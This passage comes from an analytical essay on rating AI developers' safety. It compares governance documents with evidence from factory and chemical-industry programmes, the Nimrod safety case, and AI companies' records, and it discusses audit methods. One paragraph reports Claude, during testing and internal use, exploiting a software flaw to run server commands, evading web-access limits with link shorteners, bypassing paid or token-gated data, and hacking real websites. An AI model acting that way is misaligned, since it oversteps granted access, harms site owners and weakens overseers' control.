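Under British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, assessors similarly could not assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well a team had built it. A plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety mechanisms.

### Estimates and published scores

The disqualifier-only rule can still be a coherent way to publish scores. A score doesn't have to obey the law of total probability, as an estimated probability does, because the rater designs the scale and can put its zero point anywhere.

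In the first example, the rater's estimate was 50% before looking, 53% with a framework and 33% without one. The rater could publish these changes as +3 and −17, or treat having a framework as normal, publish 0 for developers that have one and deduct 20 from those that don't. The gap between the two kinds of developer is 20 points either way. The second scale follows the disqualifier-only rule exactly. It is also consistent with Bayes' rule, because the starting score already includes the credit for having a framework, as long as the rater doesn't claim that the framework is worthless as evidence.

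This works because anyone can check in a minute whether a framework exists, so every developer gets either 0 or −20. It works less well for the release gate, which only an auditor can confirm. The estimate is 78% if an auditor finds the gate, 27% if an auditor finds none, and 50% if nobody has looked. If the rater sets the zero point at a confirmed gate and deducts points only when an auditor finds no gate, a developer that has never been audited gets the same score as one that passed, even though its estimate is 28 percentage points lower.

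## What management systems predicted in other industries

Nobody has measured how much more common good governance is among safe AI developers than unsafe ones. Researchers have studied a similar question in factories and chemical plants. Companies there adopt management systems, which are policies, assigned duties, records and checks for controlling a hazard. They also count injuries and toxic emissions, so researchers can compare companies that adopted a system with those that didn't.

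As with aviation software, a company with a management system might do better because the system works or because careful companies tend to adopt one. In either case, a rater can treat having the system as evidence.

### Certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for the newer ISO 45001. To get a certificate, a workplace had to satisfy an outside certification body that it had certain processes and procedures in place. It did not have to reach any particular injury rate, so the certificate was evidence only of its processes.

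Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury data for individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that became certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones.

To separate this head start from the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed. Suppose a workplace has 10 cases a year before certification and 7.2 afterwards, while cases at its matches fall by 10%. Without certification, the workplace would presumably have had 9 cases, so the estimated effect is the drop from 9 to 7.2, or 20%. They did estimate a 20% reduction for all injuries and illnesses, and a 24% reduction for cases in which a worker had to change jobs or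 take on restricted duties.

This method controls for lasting differences between workplaces, but not for changes that coincide with certification. For example, a new manager might apply for certification and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year. Employers also report their own injury data. Even so, the study gives good reason to think that process evidence can predict outcomes. For a rater, a certified workplace's head start in safety and the effect of certification both count in its favour.

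*A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001…* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2015) was much smaller and found less evidence of a benefit. It followed three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in Iran from 1999 to 2009. Only one certified company had a significantly lower injury rate after certification, and its rate had already fallen from about 20 injuries per 100 employees in 1999 to 16 in 2001, the year before it was certified. But the study was too small to contradict the American result. Another certified company averaged about nine injuries a year, so a 20% reduction would have prevented fewer than two, and its injury count often varied by more than that from year to year.

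### The NOSA Five-Star system

South Africa's National Occupational Safety Association (NOSA) ran a scheme that looks more like a safety rating. Its auditors scored each workplace on about 300 items, from the stacking of goods to the investigation of incidents, and converted the points into an effort score from 0 to 100%. They also calculated an injury rate per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people, counting only injuries that caused someone to miss at least one shift.

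Each star level required a minimum effort score and a maximum injury rate. Five stars required an effort score of at least 91% and an injury rate no higher than 1, while three stars required at least 61% and no higher than 3. A workplace with perfect procedures and an injury rate of 3.5 got two stars, because a high effort score could not offset a high injury rate. This system is close to the defensible version of the disqualifier-only rule, under which process evidence can raise a rating only as far as the direct evidence allows. If a rater took the lower of Larkfield's two scores, 90 for documents and 50 for tests, the result would be 50 instead of the 70 that additive scoring gives.

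In *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety…*, Hedlund (2014) surveyed 399 manufacturers that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999 to find out whether the stars predicted serious harm, and got 234 usable replies. The survey asked only about deaths and permanently disabling injuries, such as the loss of a limb, because companies can more easily leave minor injuries out of their records. The table gives the results per 10,000 workers a year. Its top row is for an elite title that some five-star companies could compete for.

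| Rating | Minimum effort score | Maximum injury rate | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite title | 95% | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Five stars | 91% | 1 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Four stars | 75% | 2 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Three stars or fewer | 40% | 5 | 1.2 | 10.0 |
| National average for manufacturing | – | – | 1.3 | 18.2 |

At national rates, the companies would have had 419 permanently disabling injuries and 38 deaths. They reported 107 such injuries and 29 deaths. Within the scheme, four-star companies had more deaths than those with fewer stars, and five-star companies had more disabling injuries than four-star ones. Hedlund concluded that the stars were a sound but imperfect predictor of serious injuries.

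The result is hard to interpret because every permanently disabling injury also counted towards the injury rate that limited a company's stars. Even if the effort score had nothing to do with safety, companies with more stars would tend to have fewer serious injuries. The survey therefore supports a rating that combines process with outcomes, but it doesn't show that the effort score added anything.

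The death figures have the same problem, but worse. Only companies with no fatal injuries could compete for the elite title, so the zero in the top row is at least partly a result of that rule. The remaining companies had 29 deaths, compared with about 32 expected from national rates, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Oddly, the companies had 74% fewer disabling injuries than expected but only 23% fewer deaths. Hedlund suggests that the national statistics may be inaccurate or that fatal accidents may have different causes. Incomplete reporting could also explain the gap, since deaths are harder to leave out of the records than injuries. The survey had no control group, and companies with few stars were less likely to reply.

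Companies could choose when to have an audit, and auditors looked back only 365 days. About a third of the companies surveyed had gaps in their audit history. One five-star company skipped its audit in 1998, when it had a fatal accident, and had five stars again in 1999. In related fieldwork, Hedlund came across a safety officer who had hidden two contractors' deaths from the auditors by letting the company's rating lapse. A rater can prevent this by examining the whole period since the last assessment.

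Earlier research on South African mines rated under a related star scheme was more negative. According to Hedlund, Eisner and Leger found in 1988 that gold mines' star ratings did not correlate with their accident rates. They noticed that reported injuries were falling at top-rated mines while deaths were not, and suspected that the scheme encouraged mines to under-report. Hedlund objects that most of the mines already had four or five stars, which left too little variation to detect a link. The criticism is fair, but it also counts against the rating, because buyers can't use a grade to choose if nearly everyone gets it.

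In 1995, a government commission on mine safety reported that very large disasters had continued at mines with high star ratings. It said the systems might have helped at some mines, but found no basis for encouraging other mines to adopt them. The disasters show that a mine could have a high rating and still be at risk of catastrophe, though they are too few to show that highly rated mines were more dangerous than the rest. An injury rate made up mostly of minor accidents was unlikely to reveal that risk.

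### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry set up Responsible Care in 1989, after the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had damaged the industry's reputation. Its main trade association required every member to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Like many ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, the codes covered what a company set up, not how much it polluted. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association did not require an outside check and had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

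King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report by law, covering about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. After it began, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

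The second finding is less certain than the first. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, though none of their models showed that membership helped. The controlled comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect in either direction. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

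Emissions across the chemical industry fell by nearly half during the period, so a member of Responsible Care could truthfully have reported great progress under the programme. A rater would have needed the figures for non-members to see that the programme might have contributed nothing to the decline.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account for the possibility that companies joined Responsible Care because they expected trouble with pollution. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect the plant under study. For example, pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join but wouldn't change emissions at its plant in Louisiana. Their published analysis covered 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted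 pollution than equivalent plants whose owners didn't. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equaled nearly four years of that decline.

That estimate of the effect of membership will be inaccurate if managers in New Jersey pass on what they learn to colleagues in Louisiana. An earlier draft, which covered fewer plants, estimated a smaller increase and found it only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the earlier draft nor the later paper found that membership reduced pollution on average. Both cover only the years before 2002, and the programme did not require outside certification in those years.

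### Outside checks, penalties and self-selection

| Programme | Outside check | Companies that joined | Outcome for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 in the US | Certification body | Safer than average | About 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| NOSA Five-Star | Auditors, at times the company chose | Unknown | Far fewer disabling injuries, but little difference in deaths outside the elite group |
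| Responsible Care before 2002 | None required | Dirtier than average | No improvement over non-members, and perhaps more pollution |

The pattern favours conditional credit, because the programme without an outside check had the worst results. But the programmes also differed in industry and in the harms they addressed, and we can't tell from three cases which difference mattered. Outside certification can also be very narrow. Hedlund describes a fatal accident at a Swedish plant just after the certifier DNV approved the plant's management system. Labour inspectors blamed systematic management mistakes, and DNV replied that it had certified only that the system existed, not that anyone followed it.

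Membership of Responsible Care was evidence of above-average pollution, so a rater who gave credit for joining would have raised grades that should have been lowered. Dirtier companies had more to gain from belonging, because it gave them some protection from critics and lawsuits. OHSAS 18001, by contrast, attracted safer workplaces, perhaps because they found the certificate easier to get. A rater therefore can't rule out that a commitment is evidence against safety. Suppose a rater thinks a company has a 50% chance of being safe, and that 40% of safe companies and 60% of unsafe ones join a programme. Joining then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, and learning that the company has joined lowers its estimated chance of being safe to 40%.

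King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from outsiders who know enough to judge each company. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body that an earlier researcher had credited with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could report its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which had the power to close a plant. It reported findings twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

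Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep the commitments they adopt. They looked at American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had committed under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor compliance record.

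This complicates the case for penalties. Close inspection seems to make a company's promise more believable, but a company that promises under threat may only want the threat to go away. The finding about poor records is more directly useful. The same promise deserves less weight from a company that has broken the rules before, and a rater can check that record without judging how well the promise is written.

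### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had met a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no fire suppression. The plane's safety case, finished the year before, had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

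The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work. According to the Haddon-Cave report, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the plane. It didn't tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how many hazards were unresolved, and gave the impression that the job was complete. The ministry's team then wrongly classed the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

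Haddon-Cave attributed these failures partly to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already assumed the plane was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. The staff who flew and maintained the planes could have challenged that belief, but very few of them knew the safety case existed.

A rater who gave points for having a safety case would have raised the Nimrod's rating. Conditional credit might have raised it too, since an independent adviser had approved the work. But the reports also listed many hazards that nobody had dealt with, which was evidence for lowering the rating. In assurance-case terms, each one was a defeater that the writers had recorded but not refuted. The reports were most useful for finding reasons to doubt the aircraft's safety, but the people responsible for checking them hadn't looked for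 any.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that military safety cases had created "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Their audits tended to examine process rather than substance, a weakness that an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had also found. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when used properly, and wanted the armed forces to keep them but rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases, now uses the Nimrod as an example of common pitfalls.

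One disaster can't show how often safety cases fail, because investigators rarely spend years examining the safety cases of aircraft that haven't crashed. The Nimrod review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The loss of the Nimrod is therefore a strong example against giving credit just for having a safety case, but not against doing the analysis.

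### Applying the findings to AI developers

The OHSAS 18001 result is the best precedent for giving AI developers credit, but most AI safety commitments are more like Responsible Care. A developer usually writes its own framework, chooses its own thresholds and reports on its own progress. Laws such as California's, which let regulators fine a developer for breaking its framework, may make these commitments more like OHSAS 18001 if officials can find out what happens inside the company.

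The workplace standard also affected injuries more directly than a safety framework affects a model's answers. A procedure for locking a machine before cleaning it protects the cleaner, and if the procedure fails, the injury gets counted. A safety framework affects a model through many more decisions, and a harmful answer may reach a user without anyone recording it. An estimate from factories therefore can't provide even a rough likelihood ratio for a framework.

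Repeating these studies for AI would be difficult because there are so few leading developers. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies. With a sample that small, the correlation between framework scores and a measure of model safety would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be statistically significant by the usual standard. The study would probably miss a weaker correlation, even if it were real and useful. Researchers could get more data by comparing many models from each developer, but models from the same company share staff, methods and policies, so they wouldn't count as independent cases.

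The strongest argument for crediting documentation concerns harms too rare for tests to find, but the evidence from other industries is weakest for those harms. Certification reduced ordinary injuries, which happen often enough to count. The NOSA companies did much better on disabling injuries than on deaths, and disasters continued at highly rated mines. None of these studies measured a reduction in rare catastrophes that would justify raising a safety rating.

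## What the record of AI developers shows

A rater can get some idea of how reliable AI companies' documents are from the companies' own conduct, but not from studies of factories. If a developer has usually done what its documents describe, a rater has more reason to believe its next document. The most detailed cases concern Anthropic, partly because it publishes so much about its own failures. A simple count of known lapses would therefore make it look worse than companies that publish less.

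### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to red-team their models, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13%.

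The scores measure what the companies publicly documented, so they don't show that the companies kept about half their promises. A company got a point if the researchers found enough public documentation from that company to show that it had done what the indicator described, and a zero if they didn't. They ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that guarded its model weights well but never mentioned it got the same zero as a company that left them unguarded. Seven of the eight commitments did not include a promise to publish anything.

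Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, or about 8 of 48 points. Eleven scored zero. Some may have kept quiet because describing their defences could help a thief, and others largely don't develop models and so had little to protect. Neither explanation shows that any company's weights were safe. A rater with only this evidence should leave weight security unrated for those eleven companies, because their zeros mean only that they said nothing about it.

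The points have the opposite weakness, because they rest on the companies' word. OpenAI's score is equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, so the public could read its account of 25 promised practices, but nobody had to check that OpenAI carried them out. OpenAI might also have done the same things without promising to. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did and which of it they would have done anyway.

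Of the commitments AI developers make, only public reporting can be broken simply by failing to publish a document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google described the release as experimental, said it had already tested the model for safety, and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. The public was using the model before outsiders could read the test results, though the delay didn't show that Google had skipped any tests.

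Whether Google broke its promise depends on when a report was due. Wang and colleagues complain that the commitments are often too vague to make clear what a company must do to meet them. A rater who wants to penalise a late card should first find a deadline that the developer accepted.

### Support for claims in model cards

A model card published on time may still contain claims that nobody can check. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a three-point scale to grade how well the documents supported 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public testing project at Stanford.

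| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims were the hardest to verify. If Larkfield's model card made 20 such claims and was typical of this sample, about five would be well supported. A rater could use those five and ask Larkfield for evidence to support the rest.

An unsubstantiated claim can still be true. Larkfield's model may well refuse dangerous requests even if its card mentions no test of this. The sample is also weak evidence about the leading companies, because anyone can post a model on Hugging Face and outside testers write the HELM reports. Mahule's figures are a good reason not to award points for the number of safety claims in a card, but they can't show how often developers' claims are false.

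A well-supported claim can also mislead if the developer chose which results to report. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns that developers may emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never ran. Academic papers on attacks may have the opposite bias, because researchers may also choose which attacks to report. A rater who reads only one kind of source will get a distorted picture, and averaging the two won't necessarily correct it.

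### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. It once contained one of the strongest promises in the industry. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

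Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its competitors do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets it will grade itself against, "rather than being hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One reason was that capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Another reason was that governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

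The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found it was not currently possible to protect model weights against the most capable states. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Competition was also part of the reasoning. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently raised a similar concern, that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

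These reasons may be good, and Anthropic announced the change openly, so it would be unfair to treat the revision as a secret breach. But a pledge to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing is difficult. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels, where the pledge seemed most likely to be difficult to keep. A rater who gave credit for the pledge in 2025 would have rewarded a constraint that Anthropic removed before reaching those levels.

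A company can also relax a commitment by redefining its threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new wording for two thresholds, one on automating AI research and one on developing novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old weapons threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" someone trying to make such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give significant help to relevant attackers but did not meet the new threshold.

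In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the new wording excludes other routes to a weapon. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to alter a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing one. If so, a framework gives a rough idea of what a company worries about but doesn't reliably predict what it will do. A rater should at least keep old versions of the framework and check each model against the thresholds in force when its developer began training it.

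### Kept promises and an eleven-month gap

Anthropic has also kept burdensome commitments. In May 2025, it activated the stricter safeguards that its policy required for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. These included classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. Anthropic says it activated the safeguards as a precaution, without being sure its models had crossed the relevant threshold. It also says the policy led it to develop better classifiers.

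In this case, a document changed the product. If Anthropic's account is right, a rater in 2024 who expected the framework to lead to better safeguards would have been correct. By 2025, outsiders could attack the classifiers directly, so a rater could judge how well they worked without relying on the framework.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, so an outsider can confirm from the dates that it met this commitment. However, the second report revealed a serious gap in the safeguards Anthropic had introduced in May 2025.

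From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Someone had applied a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording suspicious conversations. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors couldn't have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker.

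Anthropic then used one of its models to search every message people had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said finding it implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

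The company also corrected its February report, in which it had not considered the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic's February statement that it had activated the safeguards for relevant models was true of the public service, but the classifiers were still off for the contractors.

The disclosure revealed a gap that outside red-teamers could not have found by attacking the public version of Claude, because the filters on that version were working. It is also more believable than a reassuring statement would be. A company with working filters would have no reason to invent an eleven-month failure, but any company would readily say that its filters worked, whether or not they did.

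Anthropic described another failure on the contractor platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, it confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models they weren't supposed to use. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was accessible for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

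Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. These actions occurred during testing and internal use. Some cases involved websites run by US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

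Although Anthropic reported these incidents itself, they are direct evidence about how Claude behaves. A rater can add them to the model's incident record without crediting the company for its reporting policy. The list is incomplete because Anthropic doesn't notice everything. Mowshowitz points out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three cases of hacking real websites, and that Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

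The Next Web says that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so a rater can't fairly compare companies by their disclosed incidents.

The 186-page August report improved Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic's openness, assuming that the company had not left out the worst of what it knew. But Mowshowitz had expected stronger arguments that the risk from misalignment was low, and became slightly less confident that it was. Someone who rates the company and its models separately could therefore raise the company's rating and lower the models' rating after reading the report.

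### METR's review of the August report

Anthropic also had to estimate how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its framework sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. Reaching it is an early warning that AI development could accelerate further and become hard to control. Anthropic planned to have protections ready by then, including central records of all its critical AI development work and more ambitious security research.

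Anthropic said in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

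In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it omitted the uncertainty, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. Larkfield would be doing something similar if it measured a jailbreak rate of 9.9%, give or take 3 points, and told a rater with a 10% limit only that the rate was below 10%. The rater would not know how easily a slightly different test could have put the rate above the limit.

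METR's broader investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on internal data and access to staff that Anthropic provided, but METR did not test the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

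According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. But the October findings can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed it in July, because its models kept improving in between.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

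METR had also found problems with Anthropic's February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) said that the overall argument missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR also had doubts about the survey evidence, because its own earlier research had shown how hard it was to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. The review took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and in August Anthropic did estimate the acceleration. That is an improvement, even though Anthropic's public wording was too reassuring.

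The omission of the contractor platforms in February and the wording about acceleration in August both made the situation look better than it was. If a company's errors were equally likely to be reassuring or alarming, both would be reassuring a quarter of the time, so these cases don't establish a bias. Anthropic has also erred on the side of caution. When it raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", it said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz doubts that they did.

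### Whether better documents go with safer models

These cases show how documents can differ from conduct, but not whether developers with better documents have safer models. Neither Mahule nor Wang and colleagues settle that question, because they scored documents without testing the models. A direct study would need to score each developer's documentation, measure how safe its models were when the documents were scored, and include enough developers to compare.

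The third requirement is the hardest to meet because there are so few leading developers. If researchers studied ten of them and found a correlation of 0.5 between document quality and model safety (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86. The documents could therefore be an excellent guide to safety or slightly misleading. Narrowing the interval to between roughly 0.4 and 0.6 would require data from more than 200 developers.

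One unusual company could also produce most of the result. If the two measures were uncorrelated among nine developers, and a tenth scored three standard deviations above the average of those nine on both, the correlation across all ten would be about 0.47, entirely because of that one company.

*EvalSafetyGap* audited ten models and compared their capability with how often attacks on them succeeded. With so few models, the interval for the correlation ran from negative to positive, so the direction of the relationship is unclear. The study was about capability and offers no evidence about documentation, but a comparison of ten developers' policies would be no more precise.

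Company size is another problem. The six companies with the highest scores in the White House study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A rich company can afford both policy writers and safety engineers, so better documents may only show that a company is rich, which a rater can find out without them. Documents would deserve extra weight only if they also distinguished safer from less safe companies of similar size, and there are even fewer such companies to compare.

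Researchers might learn more by studying individual claims, because each developer makes many of them. Suppose Larkfield published 18 test results over several releases, and outside testers repeated every test and confirmed every result. An observer who began with no opinion and used the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to successful projects would give Larkfield's next result a 95% chance of holding up. That figure is probably too high, because one team's results are not independent and Larkfield may have published only the ones it was sure of. The record would still help a rater decide how far to trust Larkfield's next jailbreak figure, whether good or bad.

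## Checking whether a governance claim describes what happens

Outsiders can repeat a jailbreak test, but they can't see whether a committee met. Suppose Larkfield states in its framework that it releases no model until its safety group, chaired by the head of safety, has approved it. To find out whether this happens, an auditor has to read the company's records and question its staff.

### Testing one claim

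The auditor first has to settle which models the claim covers. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many models, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the safety group reviews only Larkfield's public chatbot, the claim is true only of the chatbot. Larkfield should say which models it means before the auditor opens any files, because otherwise it could narrow the claim after a bad finding.

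The auditor then asks for the decision record of the latest release. It should show when the group met, who took part, which test results they saw and what they decided. An approval dated after the launch refutes the claim for that release. If the approval came before the launch but nobody attached any test results, the group may have approved a model it knew little about. File histories can also reveal that somebody wrote the minutes a month after the meeting.

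One release is weak evidence, so the auditor also samples earlier ones. The list of releases has to come from outside the safety group, for example from the deployment system's logs, because the group's own files would not include a release that bypassed it.

Suppose Larkfield made 40 releases in two years, and 4 never went to the group. A random sample of 10 has a 30% chance of missing all 4, and even a sample of 20 has a 5% chance. With so few releases, the auditor should compare approval and launch dates for all 40, and sample only for slower work, such as reading what the group discussed.

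Interviews help the auditor find out how staff make decisions in practice. The auditor should talk separately to members of the group, the engineers who launch models and the product managers who want them launched quickly. People will usually say yes if asked whether they follow the release policy, so it is more useful to ask what happened the last time the group wanted a delay. If nobody can remember a delay, the group may approve whatever it receives, or engineers may fix problems before they bring it a model. Emails and test results from the weeks before each approval can help the auditor tell which is happening.

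The auditor also looks for ways around the review, such as emergency releases, exceptions signed by an executive, and updates that staff classed as too small to review. Larkfield's software may block the launch of a model that has no recorded approval, or it may let any engineer with the right password launch it anyway. The auditor can ask an engineer to try this on a test system. An override that Larkfield recorded and explained still breaks the promise, but it suggests that the company doesn't hide its exceptions.

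Last, the auditor should repeat some of the tests the group relied on. Suppose the group's papers report that 15 of 500 jailbreaks succeeded, but 35 succeed when the auditor tries a comparable 500 on the same version. If the true rate were the same both times, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Larkfield may have run the test several times and shown the group only the best result. In that case, the group approved the model before release, as promised, but on misleading information. The auditor also needs to confirm that customers are using the version the group approved.

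Larkfield might refuse to hand over some of these records. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, like those in other fields, draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification.

If Larkfield passes every check, the auditor can report that Larkfield applied its release gate to the releases examined, but not that the gate made any model safer.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

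The auditor needs enough time and access to do all of this. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. Each level includes the access provided at the lower levels. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
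| 1: limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Some access to models' internals, samples of logs, decision records, and interviews across the company | Months at least | $1 million or more | Anything outside the sample, long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs |
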